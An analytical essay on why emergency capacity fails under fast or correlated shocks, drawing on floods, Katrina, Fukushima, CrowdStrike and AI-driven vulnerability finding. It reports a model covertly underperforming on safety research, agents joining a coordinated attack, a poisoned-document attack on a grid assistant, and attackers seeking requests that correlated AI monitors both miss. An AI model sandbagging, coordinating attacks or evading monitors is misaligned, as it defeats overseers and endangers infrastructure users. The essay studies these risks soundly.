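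Country A has the higher average but no chance of success. Country B would probably fail too, since the chance that all 12 of its capabilities work is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of success, it would need each capability to work about 99 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the capabilities fail independently. If they tend to succeed or fail together, Country B's chance is higher, but at most 90 per cent.

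An average is less misleading when capabilities can replace one another. For example, a hospital short of nurses may be able to borrow some from elsewhere. But anyone making the offset claim would need to know which kind of emergency they face before deciding how to add up the scores.

The pilot's figures are too preliminary to settle that. Mengesha and colleagues rated the capabilities themselves, no more than twice each, and write that they do not hold strongly to the results. They were judging responses to events that no government has faced. When several scenarios fitted the same slot in their library, they chose the more severe one, which may have increased the number of capabilities that seemed indispensable. But they left 52 capabilities unrated, and some of those may also be indispensable.

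The ratings also cover only what governments would need, so finding out what any particular government has would take a separate audit. The UK's National Capabilities Assessment is one exercise that could include such an audit. In 2026 it covered 23 national response capabilities and, for the first time, used a red team, a group assigned to look for weaknesses. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it still lacks a set of AI scenarios to test those capabilities against.

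## Why does capacity fail in fast or correlated shocks?

A government may have all the capabilities an emergency requires and still be unable to use them in time, because a fast-onset shock does its harm before institutions can detect it, decide and act. A correlated shock can leave too little help even when there is enough time, because it strikes many places or systems at once, or disables the responders along with the people they serve.

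### The timing condition

Response can prevent a particular harm only if

**detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm occurs**

Suppose malicious software will take 40 minutes to spread through a hospital's network. The staff need 15 minutes to notice it, 30 to agree to disconnect the network and 10 to do so, for a total of 55. Doubling the number of technicians might cut the last step to 5 minutes, but the response would still take 50. Letting the engineer on duty disconnect the network without asking anyone might cut the decision to 2 minutes and the total to 27. An index that counts technicians would rise with the first change but not the second, even though only the second brings the response under 40 minutes.

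Harm often builds up gradually, so a late response can still reduce it. If the same software reached one hospital after another at a steady rate over four hours, a country that stopped it after two hours would protect half of them. But extra crews can't help a hospital once its own deadline has passed.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI security in services such as power, water and health care. One of its five criteria for judging whether such a service can safely use advanced AI is the time from detection to containment. The review argues that operators have long assumed that decisions happen at a human pace, while AI lets attackers move faster and leaves operators less time to respond. It does not measure how much less. Recent floods provide better evidence of how response time is spent, because investigators have reconstructed two of them almost minute by minute.

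### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, torrential rain caused flash floods in eastern Spain that killed 238 people, 230 of them in the province of Valencia, and did about €17 billion of damage, as Beneyto, Cachay-Melly and colleagues report in *Reconstruction of the October 2024 catastrophic flooding* (2026). Two days earlier, the national weather agency had forecast a 70 per cent chance of torrential rain, according to ABC News' *Flood survivors say regional Spanish officials waited too long to warn them*.

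Many of the times below come from a chronology by MITECO (2024), Spain's environment ministry. The ministry oversees the national weather agency and the river authority, so it had an interest in showing that they gave enough warning. The other times come mainly from emergency calls and testimony in a judge's investigation, as reported by the newspaper Ara in *The DANA judge asserts that the Mazón government "knew perfectly well"* (2025) and by Safe Communities Portugal, a safety organisation. The Poyo ravine, which is often dry, runs through several towns just south of the city of Valencia.

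| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:36 | The weather agency issues a red warning, its highest, for part of the province |
| 11:40 | Flow in the Poyo ravine reaches 264 cubic metres a second |
| 13:00 | The regional president announces that the storm will weaken by 18:00 |
| 15:50 | Flow in the ravine has fallen to 29 cubic metres a second |
| 17:10 | Emergency calls already indicate that the ravine has overflowed |
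| About 18:30 | Water starts to enter streets, houses and garages in several towns |
| 18:35 | Officials are discussing an alert to every mobile phone in the area |
| 18:40 | Flow in the ravine reaches 1,686 cubic metres a second |
| 19:00–20:00 | Most of the victims disappear |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends the alert |

The flow in the ravine rose almost sixtyfold in less than three hours, after falling for most of the afternoon. MITECO lists several automatic rain alerts between 16:13 and 18:43 but no message about the flow. Staff were overstretched. At 16:13 the weather agency missed two calls from the regional emergency service because its forecaster was on another call, and at 18:09 and 18:10 the regional service did not answer the agency's calls. More gauges and more people to answer phones could have shortened these delays.

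Most of the delay after 18:35 was of a different kind. The head of the region's emergency call service told the judge that officials were already considering the alert at that time, according to Ara. They took another 96 minutes to send it. A technician testified that the regional emergencies minister had ordered staff to wait for her authorisation, as Ara reports in *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*. The minister acknowledged that she learned only at 20:00 that the alert system existed, although her government had set it up in 2023, according to the NZ Herald. The technician also said that officials had first considered an alert because the river authority feared that a dam on another river might fail.

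Most people would have needed to do little in response to an earlier alert. Ara's *The water was up to his neck when they sent the alert* reports that 103 bodies were found on ground floors and 35 in car parks and basements. Many of these people could probably have saved themselves by taking a few minutes to go upstairs, or by staying there instead of going down to move a car. Almost half of the victims were over 70, so some would have needed help. But an alert at 18:35 would have given people at least some time before the worst hour, whereas the actual alert came after it, at 20:11.

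The wording of the alert mattered too. In October 2026, the judge found "clear indications" that two former senior officials could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district on the edge of the city. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that she identified errors in the text of the alert and in the officials' understanding of their own powers. According to elDiario.es' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026), she thought a message telling people to go to higher floors could have saved lives there if sent before 20:57. These are findings in a criminal investigation, and no court has convicted anyone. They are consistent with her earlier remarks, reported by Reuters, that officials had the information but ignored it, failed to understand it or failed to act on it.

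### Texas, July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, flash floods on the Guadalupe and other rivers in the Texas Hill Country killed at least 135 people. Kerr County had 117 confirmed deaths, including most of the 28 people who died at Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls. The dead at the camp were 25 campers, two young counsellors and the director.

Two official inquiries have reconstructed the night of the flood: the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) and the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). The time of the first emergency call comes from The Texas Tribune. The village of Hunt is about five miles downstream of the camp, and the town of Kerrville is further down the river.

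| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:18, 3 July | The weather service announces that flooding is possible overnight |
| 01:14, 4 July | It sends a flash flood warning to phones, radio and television |
| 02:52 | The first emergency call about the flood comes in |
| About 03:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt, and Camp Mystic's director starts to evacuate cabins |
| After 03:26 | The water becomes too high for girls in the last cabins to walk out |
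| 04:03 | The weather service declares a flash flood emergency near Hunt |
| 05:10 | The river peaks at Hunt at 37.5 feet |
| 05:34 | A second emergency alert covers the river down to Kerrville |
| About 06:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Kerrville |

The warning at 01:14 came 106 minutes before the river flooded at Hunt, well above the weather service's 65-minute goal. The camp is upstream, so it would have had slightly less time, but the legislators concluded that everyone in the cabins could still have walked the short distance to higher ground at 03:00.

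They did not do so because the camp had no evacuation plan for floods. Under its written instructions, campers were to stay in their cabins. After the warning, the director had staff move boats and other equipment away from the river. He and two other men later began driving the girls out, a few cabins at a time. Nobody used the loudspeakers, which seem to have been working, and most of the other adults nearby, at least 39 in all, took no part in the evacuation. Nearly all the cabin counsellors had no phones or radios.

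The county was no better prepared. Its emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, with no deputy on duty. Forecasters began calling at about 03:38 but did not reach the sheriff's office until 04:32 or the coordinator until 06:19. The county's plan called for "high readiness" as soon as the weather service issued a flash flood warning, which could include evacuating low-lying areas.

A shortage of rescue capacity was not the main problem. By 3 July, the state had activated rescue boats and helicopters with hoists. State game wardens reached Camp Mystic by helicopter at about 10:00, roughly seven hours after the flood. With twice as many helicopters, they might have found survivors and bodies sooner, but they could hardly have reached the cabins in the half-hour when rescue mattered most.

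Some other resources would have saved time. The fork that runs past the camp had no river gauges upstream of Hunt, so forecasters could not see the flood wave coming. The camp's night watchman told CNN that many of the rain gauges he checked online were not working, according to a timeline carried by WSVN. Better measurements upstream might have brought forward Kerrville's first phone warning, which came only 26 minutes before the flood. Forecasters had issued a warning for the river at Kerrville at 03:33, but this type of warning does not go to phones. Sending it to phones would mostly require a change in policy.

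Staffing at the weather service is a less clear case. Six of the local office's 27 posts were vacant, including the liaison to county officials. Staff said the vacancies did not affect their forecasts or warnings, and the office brought in extra forecasters that night. But the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reported these statements without testing them, and a full-time liaison might have ensured that the county had a deputy coordinator forecasters could reach.

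Fear of false alarms was a weak reason for delay at Camp Mystic. Officials may hesitate to act on every warning because false alarms are disruptive and lead people to stop believing warnings. But between October 2007 and the start of July 2025, the weather service issued only two flash flood warnings for the camp during its season, so a rule that moved the girls uphill at every warning would have disturbed very few nights.

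The camp had also done better with much less technology. In July 1932, the river at Hunt reached 36.6 feet, less than a foot below the 2025 peak. The campers were at lunch when the water approached, and their director sent them out the back door and up a hill. The flood washed away at least three cabins. Children who are awake and in one room are far easier to move, so comparing the two directors would be unfair, but the 1932 evacuation needed very little equipment.

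Both floods suggest that money speeds up detection more reliably than decisions. Decisions depend on who has authority, whether that person knows it, and whether a rule tells them when to act. Divided responsibility can add to the delay. Early warnings failed in the 2021 floods that killed more than 200 people in Germany and Belgium, and a European Environment Agency analysis attributed the failure to fragmented responsibilities and limits on data sharing, according to the news service Context.

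The same problem could arise with AI if lawyers and executives have to agree before a company shuts off a model that is helping to attack hospitals. If the company claims that its monitoring systems and incident teams offset the model's hazards, but doesn't count the hours spent on that decision, it leaves out the kind of delay that did the most harm in Valencia.

### Sharing a reserve

A country rarely keeps enough ambulances, hospital beds or incident teams in each town for that town's worst day. It relies on towns borrowing from one another, which works well as long as they do not all need help at once.

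Suppose 100 towns share a reserve of ambulances. On an average day they can manage with their own, but each town's demand varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. If every pair of towns has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of their total demand is

**√(100 + 100 × 99 × *ρ*)**

The first term, 100, is the sum of the towns' individual variances. The second term adds the effect of towns' demands moving together, counted over 9,900 ordered pairs of towns. If total demand follows a normal distribution, a reserve of three standard deviations would be enough on all but about one day in 740.

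| Correlation between towns | Standard deviation of total demand | Reserve needed | Reserve per town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 (all move together) | 100 | 300 | 3 |

If demands are independent, a busy day in one town usually coincides with a quiet day in another, so a shared reserve needs to be only a tenth of the total the towns would need if each kept its own reserve of 3. Sharing does not reduce that total if all demands move together.

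The middle row is the most worrying for a planner because a correlation of 0.1 is weak enough to miss in everyday records, yet it more than triples the reserve the towns need. If they assume independence and keep only 30, they will run short on about 18 per cent of days instead of one in 740. Adding more towns barely helps at this correlation. With 10,000 towns, the reserve per town would still be about 0.95, compared with 0.03 if the towns were independent.

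Average demand is the same in all three rows, so an assessor who looks only at averages will miss the difference. Past records may also understate the correlation, because ordinary accidents happen separately in each town while a major storm hits all of them.

In *Increasing stress on disaster-risk finance due to large floods* (2014), Brenden Jongman and colleagues showed that extreme river flows are strongly correlated across Europe's river basins. Floods in June 2013, for example, did about €12 billion of damage across several countries. Jongman and colleagues estimated that losses as extreme as those already observed could become more than twice as frequent by 2050, as the climate changes and people build more in flood-prone areas. Average losses could rise from about €5 billion a year to more than €23 billion.

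Countries that suffer a major disaster can apply to the European Union's Solidarity Fund, which has a fixed annual budget. When several large rivers flood together, many countries ask for money in the same year, and each can expect a smaller share. Jongman and colleagues argued that Europe could largely manage the larger losses through wider insurance, better flood protection or bigger contributions from member states, although these options would distribute the costs quite differently.

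### When one cause disables the help as well

Real shocks often damage the reserve itself, which stays intact in the ambulance example. Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 per cent of New Orleans in August 2005, including the city's police headquarters. A panel appointed by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, found that the storm had disabled 38 emergency call centres and cut more than three million phone lines across the region. Many police officers and firefighters had lost their homes.

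A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that Hurricane Katrina's damage to communications had impaired command and left officials without a clear picture of events. An accurate count of New Orleans' police officers, radios and call centres on the day before the storm would have greatly overstated the help available the day after. Much of the later help came from outside the area the storm had hit, including National Guard troops from other states.

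A single shock can disable several backups at once. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the external power supply to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled most of the generators, the seawater pumps that cooled them, and the batteries for reactors 1 and 2. Two air-cooled generators stayed dry, but the water had flooded the switchgear needed to deliver their power. Only one generator, at reactor 6, kept supplying electricity, and the fuel in three other reactors melted.

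At Fukushima, many of the generators, batteries and switchgear were in basements on the same low site, so one flood could disable layers of protection that seemed separate. Suppose each of two backups fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if one emergency in 1,000 also brings a flood that disables both, they fail together about ten times as often, and a third backup in the same basement would help little.

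In July 2024, a shared piece of software caused a similar failure on computers across the world. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that many large organisations use to detect intruders. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and some emergency call centres.

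CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed usually could not download the correction, because they crashed again whenever they restarted. Technicians often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and some machines also needed a long recovery key to unlock the disk. Every affected organisation needed technicians in the same few days, so few could lend theirs to anyone else. Nearly all the machines were back online after about ten days.

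Thapa and colleagues warn that shared AI models and suppliers could expose "otherwise independent organizations" to the same risk. In their hypothetical example, an AI assistant helps electricity grid operators diagnose faults. If an attacker corrupts a document that the assistant relies on, it may recommend an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator may accept it. Other automated tools may then reuse the wrong information, spreading the problem and slowing the repair. The CrowdStrike outage shows that a single supplier can already cause failures on this scale without an attacker.

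AI agents can also make shocks more correlated by coordinating with one another. About 700 agents joined a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR.

### Models that make the same mistakes

AI developers increasingly use one model to check another, for example by having it flag dangerous requests or grade the other model's work. This adds a lot of oversight capacity cheaply, because a company can run thousands of copies of a checker. How much protection it gives depends on whether the checker detects what the other model misses.

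Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers from more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

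Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In the second set, two models of average accuracy, with different makers and designs, still gave the same wrong answer roughly 40 per cent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, checkers will become more accurate, but their remaining errors will overlap more with those of the models they check.

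Some wrong answers are tempting to anybody, so two models should make the same mistake more often than random guessing would predict. People who misread a question would also tend to choose the same wrong option. But the reason for the agreement makes little difference to oversight, because a supervisor who compares two models' answers learns of a problem only when they differ. If errors were random, the answers would differ in 67 per cent of the cases where both models were wrong. In the first set of results, they differed in only 40 per cent.

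Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as correct. The judges consistently overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer they would have given too. They tended to overrate models from their own company the most.

The same study simulated hiring, with each firm using a model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms chose interviewees at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a model picked at random from the 20 available, around 20 per cent got none. Part of this increase is legitimate, since some applicants were a poor fit for the job. Some firms would also have picked the same model. Still, applying to 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

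A similar calculation applies to safety checks. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of dangerous requests get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.1, the figure is 1.9 per cent, and at 0.5 it is 5.5 per cent. In that last case, a developer that assumed independence would underestimate the share getting through by a factor of more than five. An attacker could raise that share further by searching for requests that both checkers miss.

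These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on exam questions, so they do not establish how often today's monitors miss the same dangerous behaviour. A developer could measure this by giving several monitors the same planted attacks and counting how many get past all of them. Until it has done so, it should not multiply the monitors' failure rates together to estimate how often they all fail. Human reviewers, or simple rules that block certain actions regardless of a model's judgement, may add more protection than another model would, because they are likely to fail in different ways.

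### Stopping software from the centre

Floods may be a misleading guide to AI, because people can halt some kinds of software harm centrally and quickly. Nobody could stop the rain over Valencia, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, or block a particular kind of request everywhere within minutes. If a thousand hospitals use the same model and it has a dangerous fault, the developer can also fix it for all of them with one change, whereas a thousand different models might need separate fixes.

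This advantage supports a limited form of the offset claim. A model that its developer can shut off in five minutes is safer than an otherwise identical model that nobody can shut off. The CrowdStrike outage is evidence for this too. Computers that were off during those 78 minutes and came online after the company withdrew the update escaped the fault.

But withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Similarly, if criminals have used a model to break into a hospital, shutting off the model will not remove them from the hospital's network or restore its records. Software makers can publish fixes centrally, but organisations may take a long time to install them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so central control is an argument for releasing a hazardous model only through the developer's own servers.

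Developers can also reduce the correlation before anything goes wrong. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to send future updates to a small group of machines first and to the rest in stages. If a fault appears in the first 1 per cent, technicians have a hundredth as many machines to repair. An AI developer can release a model in the same way, although this works best for faults that appear quickly, because a weakness that an attacker discovers six months later will already be present everywhere.

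Someone also has to decide to use the switch. Early signs of harm are often ambiguous, and a company loses money and customers if it shuts down a popular model over a false alarm. The decision gets harder as more people depend on the model. If hospitals use it to schedule operations and power companies use it to diagnose faults, turning it off would interrupt all of them at once. The shutdown itself could then be a correlated shock, unless they have practised working without the model.

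## How do hazard and capacity change each other?

A country can misjudge its risk if it treats hazard and capacity as independent, even if it allows for delays and shared failures. In the warehouse example, the town doubled its capacity and nothing else changed. A real town with a new fire crew might let a builder put flats beside the warehouse, so an accident would reach more people. With AI, the hazard can also change the capacity, because defenders use the same kinds of models as attackers.

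### Building behind the levee

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low-lying land. According to the National Academies, the geographer Gilbert White and others showed that many such structures were inadequate and that some made places more vulnerable. In the early 1940s, these structures had seemed enough to control flood damage in the United States. White's study *Human Adjustment to Floods* appeared in 1945. His best-known line, "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man," appears in ASFPM's *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, a profile by an association of American floodplain managers.

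The levee effect is the tendency of protective works to draw more people and property into the protected area, so a failure does more harm. A levee stops ordinary floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build on it. They may also stop raising their floors or buying insurance. In the formula, the levee makes a flood less likely but increases exposure and vulnerability.

Suppose a river has a 1 in 20 chance each year of flooding 100 houses, and a levee cuts that chance to 1 in 200. The average number of houses flooded per year is the yearly chance of a flood multiplied by the number of houses it would reach.

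| Situation | Yearly chance of a flood | Houses | Average flooded per year | Flooded in one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1 in 20 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Levee, no new houses | 1 in 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Levee, 300 new houses | 1 in 200 | 400 | 2 | 400 |

Even with the new houses, the levee reduces average losses from 5 houses a year to 2. Since it made floods ten times rarer, average losses would exceed their old level only if the number of houses grew more than tenfold. But losses would have fallen by half as much again without the new houses, and a flood that gets past the levee now destroys 400 houses instead of 100, which might be too many for the town to rebuild.

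Protection can also enlarge the hazard. *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of forest fires. When firefighters quickly put out every small fire, dead wood builds up, and a fire they fail to contain has more to burn.

### New Orleans

For almost three centuries, New Orleans rebuilt after each flood and often raised its levees, usually to a height based on the last storm. In 1965, Hurricane Betsy displaced more than 300,000 people and destroyed 27,000 houses. The levees built afterward doubled the protected area, and new suburbs filled much of it.

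The planners had counted on this growth. Beatley (2009), in *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina*, quotes the planning scholar Raymond Burby's finding that protecting existing development supplied only 21 per cent of the benefits needed to justify the project. The other 79 per cent were to come from new development that the levees would make possible.

In 2005, Hurricane Katrina broke through major floodwalls in New Orleans and overwhelmed the city's emergency services. Kates and colleagues estimate that about 1,570 people from Louisiana died, most of them in New Orleans, and that the city lost $40–50 billion. Burby's *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) describes a "safe development paradox", in which the federal government's efforts to make hazardous areas safer substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses.

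The levee effect explains why so much property stood behind the floodwalls, but not why the floodwalls broke, which was partly because they were poorly built. The levees may also have attracted less building than the planners forecast. A later Army Corps of Engineers reanalysis, summarised in *Lake Pontchartrain, La., and Vicinity* (1983), found little evidence of significant benefits from development induced by the levees, mainly because hardly any nearby land had a much lower risk of hurricane flooding. Many people might therefore have built on the low ground even without the levees.

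The Center for Progressive Reform's *Hurricane Katrina and the Perversity Thesis* warns that claims about protective programmes backfiring usually rest on plausible causal stories that rarely survive scrutiny. One city's history can't settle whether levees backfire, so it helps to look at measurements from many of them.

### How large is the effect?

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, studied thousands of American levee systems using about 70 years of land-use records. They aligned the records by the year each levee was built and compared urban growth on the protected floodplain with growth in the surrounding county. After construction, growth sped up more on the floodplain than in the county, and this effect was stronger in the central and western United States. The effect seems to have gradually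 reversed, which they tentatively credit to regulation.

Growth varied a lot around the average, and in some counties urban growth slowed after the levee was built. Governments may also build levees where they already expect growth, so the levees may not have caused all of the growth that followed. The study measured urban area, which is only one part of flood risk.

Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, compared neighbourhoods on either side of the boundaries of levee-protected areas, before and after a 1936 law that led to levees protecting about 5 per cent of US land. House prices rose inside the protected areas relative to those outside. Population density rose in some of their calculations and fell in others, so the evidence that levees drew in more people is mixed. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation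 and Resilience*, estimate that levees raise the value of protected homes by 3 per cent and lower home values by 1 per cent in nearby areas where they make flooding worse. Higher prices suggest that buyers value the protection, and they mean that more wealth is at risk even where the population stays the same.

Ouazad and Kahn also simulated how expectations affect growth. In one version, the government could commit to letting its levees gradually wear out. In the other, it could not, and it built a much larger system. Three to four times as many people then moved onto the floodplain, partly because they expected the government to keep protecting them. Once people live there, it becomes very hard for the government to let the levees wear out.

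In models by the hydrologist Giuliano Di Baldassarre and colleagues, a community raises its levees after a flood, gradually forgets the danger and settles closer to the river. Floods become rarer but more destructive. These deliberately simple models show how the effect could arise, without estimating its size in any real valley.

Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020), in *The safe development paradox*, did estimate its size by simulating the European Union up to 2050. In one version, governments considered raising their dikes only after a flood. In the other, they reviewed them every six years and raised them whenever the benefits exceeded the costs. Households decided whether to flood-proof their homes and tended to underestimate the danger when there had been no recent flood. The simulation also included faster population growth behind new dikes, based on Dutch data from 1960 to 2000.

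| Result in 2050 | Governments act after floods | Governments act in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly damage to homes | about €10 billion | about €4.5 billion |
| Damage from an extreme flood, median region | baseline | 4.4–5.9% higher |
| Share of residential areas with flood-proofed or raised homes | 39% | 36% |

Acting in advance cut average yearly damage by more than half but increased damage from extreme floods by about 5 per cent in the median region. The increase was at least 10 per cent in a quarter of regions, and damage doubled in a few. Most of the increase came from households that no longer protected their homes.

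Building rules removed most of the increase. When governments that acted in advance also required builders to raise new homes above the ground, damage from extreme floods in the median region stayed within 2 per cent of the baseline. The damage was 9 to 21 per cent below the baseline when households judged the risk correctly, which governments might encourage with tax cuts or insurance discounts.

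These results depend on their assumptions, and the Dutch growth figures may not suit Bulgaria or Italy. The results still support the reply that protection can be well worth having despite the levee effect. Burby reached a compatible conclusion about the United States, arguing that good local planning can limit disaster losses.

Protection can reduce total damage and still leave some people worse off. UC Davis describes research on the Sny levee system, on the Mississippi in Illinois. The levees prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year. But for up to a third of the homes behind them, the risk of damage was higher than it would have been without the levees, because a levee failure is so destructive.

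### Safeguards and dependence on AI

The AI counterpart of the levee effect would begin with a safeguard that makes failures rarer. The developer then releases the model more widely, and hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on it. They may also drop their own precautions, such as keeping staff who can do the work without the model. If the safeguard then fails, the failure does more harm than it would have done earlier.

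Suppose 20 hospitals use a model that has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a fault that disrupts all of them. A new safeguard cuts the chance to 1 in 100, and the number of hospitals using the model grows to 60. The average number disrupted per year falls from 1 to 0.6. But if the country's incident teams can help only 30 hospitals at once, a fault would now leave 30 without help, whereas before, the teams could have helped all 20. An assessment of the teams' capacity from before the expansion would be out of date, even though the teams hadn't changed.

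Evidence supports only parts of this sequence. Developers release models more widely once they consider their safeguards adequate, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with a model in the same class as one it had restricted in April. Dependence is also growing. Thapa and colleagues report that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than methods for checking its safety are maturing, and that some of this use is undocumented.

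But this doesn't establish that safeguards cause the dependence. If organisations adopt AI before anyone has properly checked it, they are probably responding more to its usefulness than to its safety. The claim that they relax their own precautions because they trust the developer's is an inference from floods. A study could test it by checking whether hospitals ran fewer drills or kept fewer staff trained in manual procedures after a developer announced a major safeguard. Until such research exists, the levee effect in AI is a reasonable hypothesis, and the size of any effect is unknown.

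If the effect occurs, the equivalent of a building rule might limit it. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an operator restricts what an AI system can reach and do, requires human approval for some actions, and can reverse the system's changes. A hospital might let a model suggest changes to the surgery schedule but not make them. Like raised houses, these limits would reduce the harm if the main protection failed.

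### AI as a help to defenders

Releasing an AI model that finds software flaws can increase both the hazard and society's capacity to deal with it, because the model can also help the people who repair those flaws. This differs from a hazard such as a flood, which doesn't help a town build embankments.

According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models went from finding under 20 per cent of the software flaws in one academic test in early 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. The flaw reports that people send to software projects with the help of AI used to be mostly worthless but are now often good.

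Large companies are turning these discoveries into repairs. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). In an update on its security project, Anthropic wrote that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in reporting such successes, but Microsoft's total is hard to explain without an increase in defensive capacity.

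### A growing backlog

Finding a software flaw is only the first step towards removing it. Someone has to check that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write a fix. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install the fix. If AI speeds up the first step more than the others, unfinished work piles up.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides unusually detailed figures on this. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the project began in April 2026 and gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also does its own searches for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and alter and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

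Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported to these maintainers. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with its May figures, which Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, quoted at the time.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
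| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, because Anthropic reported more than six new flaws for each one that maintainers patched. At the average pace of those months, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if nobody reported another. This estimate is rough because maintainers may get faster and some of the reports will turn out not to need a fix.

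In November, the security company VulnCheck published a lower count of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. The sum, 5,083, is almost the same as the dashboard's total for reported flaws, so the disagreement is over whether maintainers have fixed 217 or 629.

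The ledger probably lags behind actual repairs. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until maintainers have had time to repair it, so some entries may still be listed as reported after a fix exists. Between VulnCheck's reviews in September and November, the number of fixes rose by 15 in the ledger and by 208 on the dashboard. Cornelißen concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism is valid and some rests on a misreading. He also points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may repair flaws in their own products without the ledger recording it, which would make the project look less useful than it is.

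Either way, human effort is the limiting factor. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed about one in six and judged 94 per cent of those to be real. Anthropic says it and these firms have confirmed many more flaws than they have had the capacity to report.

Wrong or exaggerated reports also take up maintainers' time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design fixes. In such cases, the new tool uses up part of the capacity it was meant to add.

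AI could also help with the later steps, but asking a model for a patch won't be enough. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom produced a complete repair. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. The tests began in May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Results on six difficult flaws are also a poor guide to routine repairs. Still, Mierczuk and colleagues found that the work needed supervision from skilled engineers, who are already in short supply for checking reports.

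Another difficulty is that oversight capacity built on AI may depend on the system being overseen. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) provides evidence for this, reporting that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### From flaws to harm

Counts of flaws and patches do not measure harm. Most of the flaws AI finds were already in the software, so a longer list may only mean that people know about more of them. Installing 1,400 patches in a month is also a lot of work for a hospital with two technicians. A backlog of private reports is dangerous mainly if attackers can find the same flaws before the fixes arrive.

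Different people can find the same software flaws. In an earlier VulnCheck review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The duplication was harmless in those cases, but an attacker with a similar model might find the same flaw and tell nobody.

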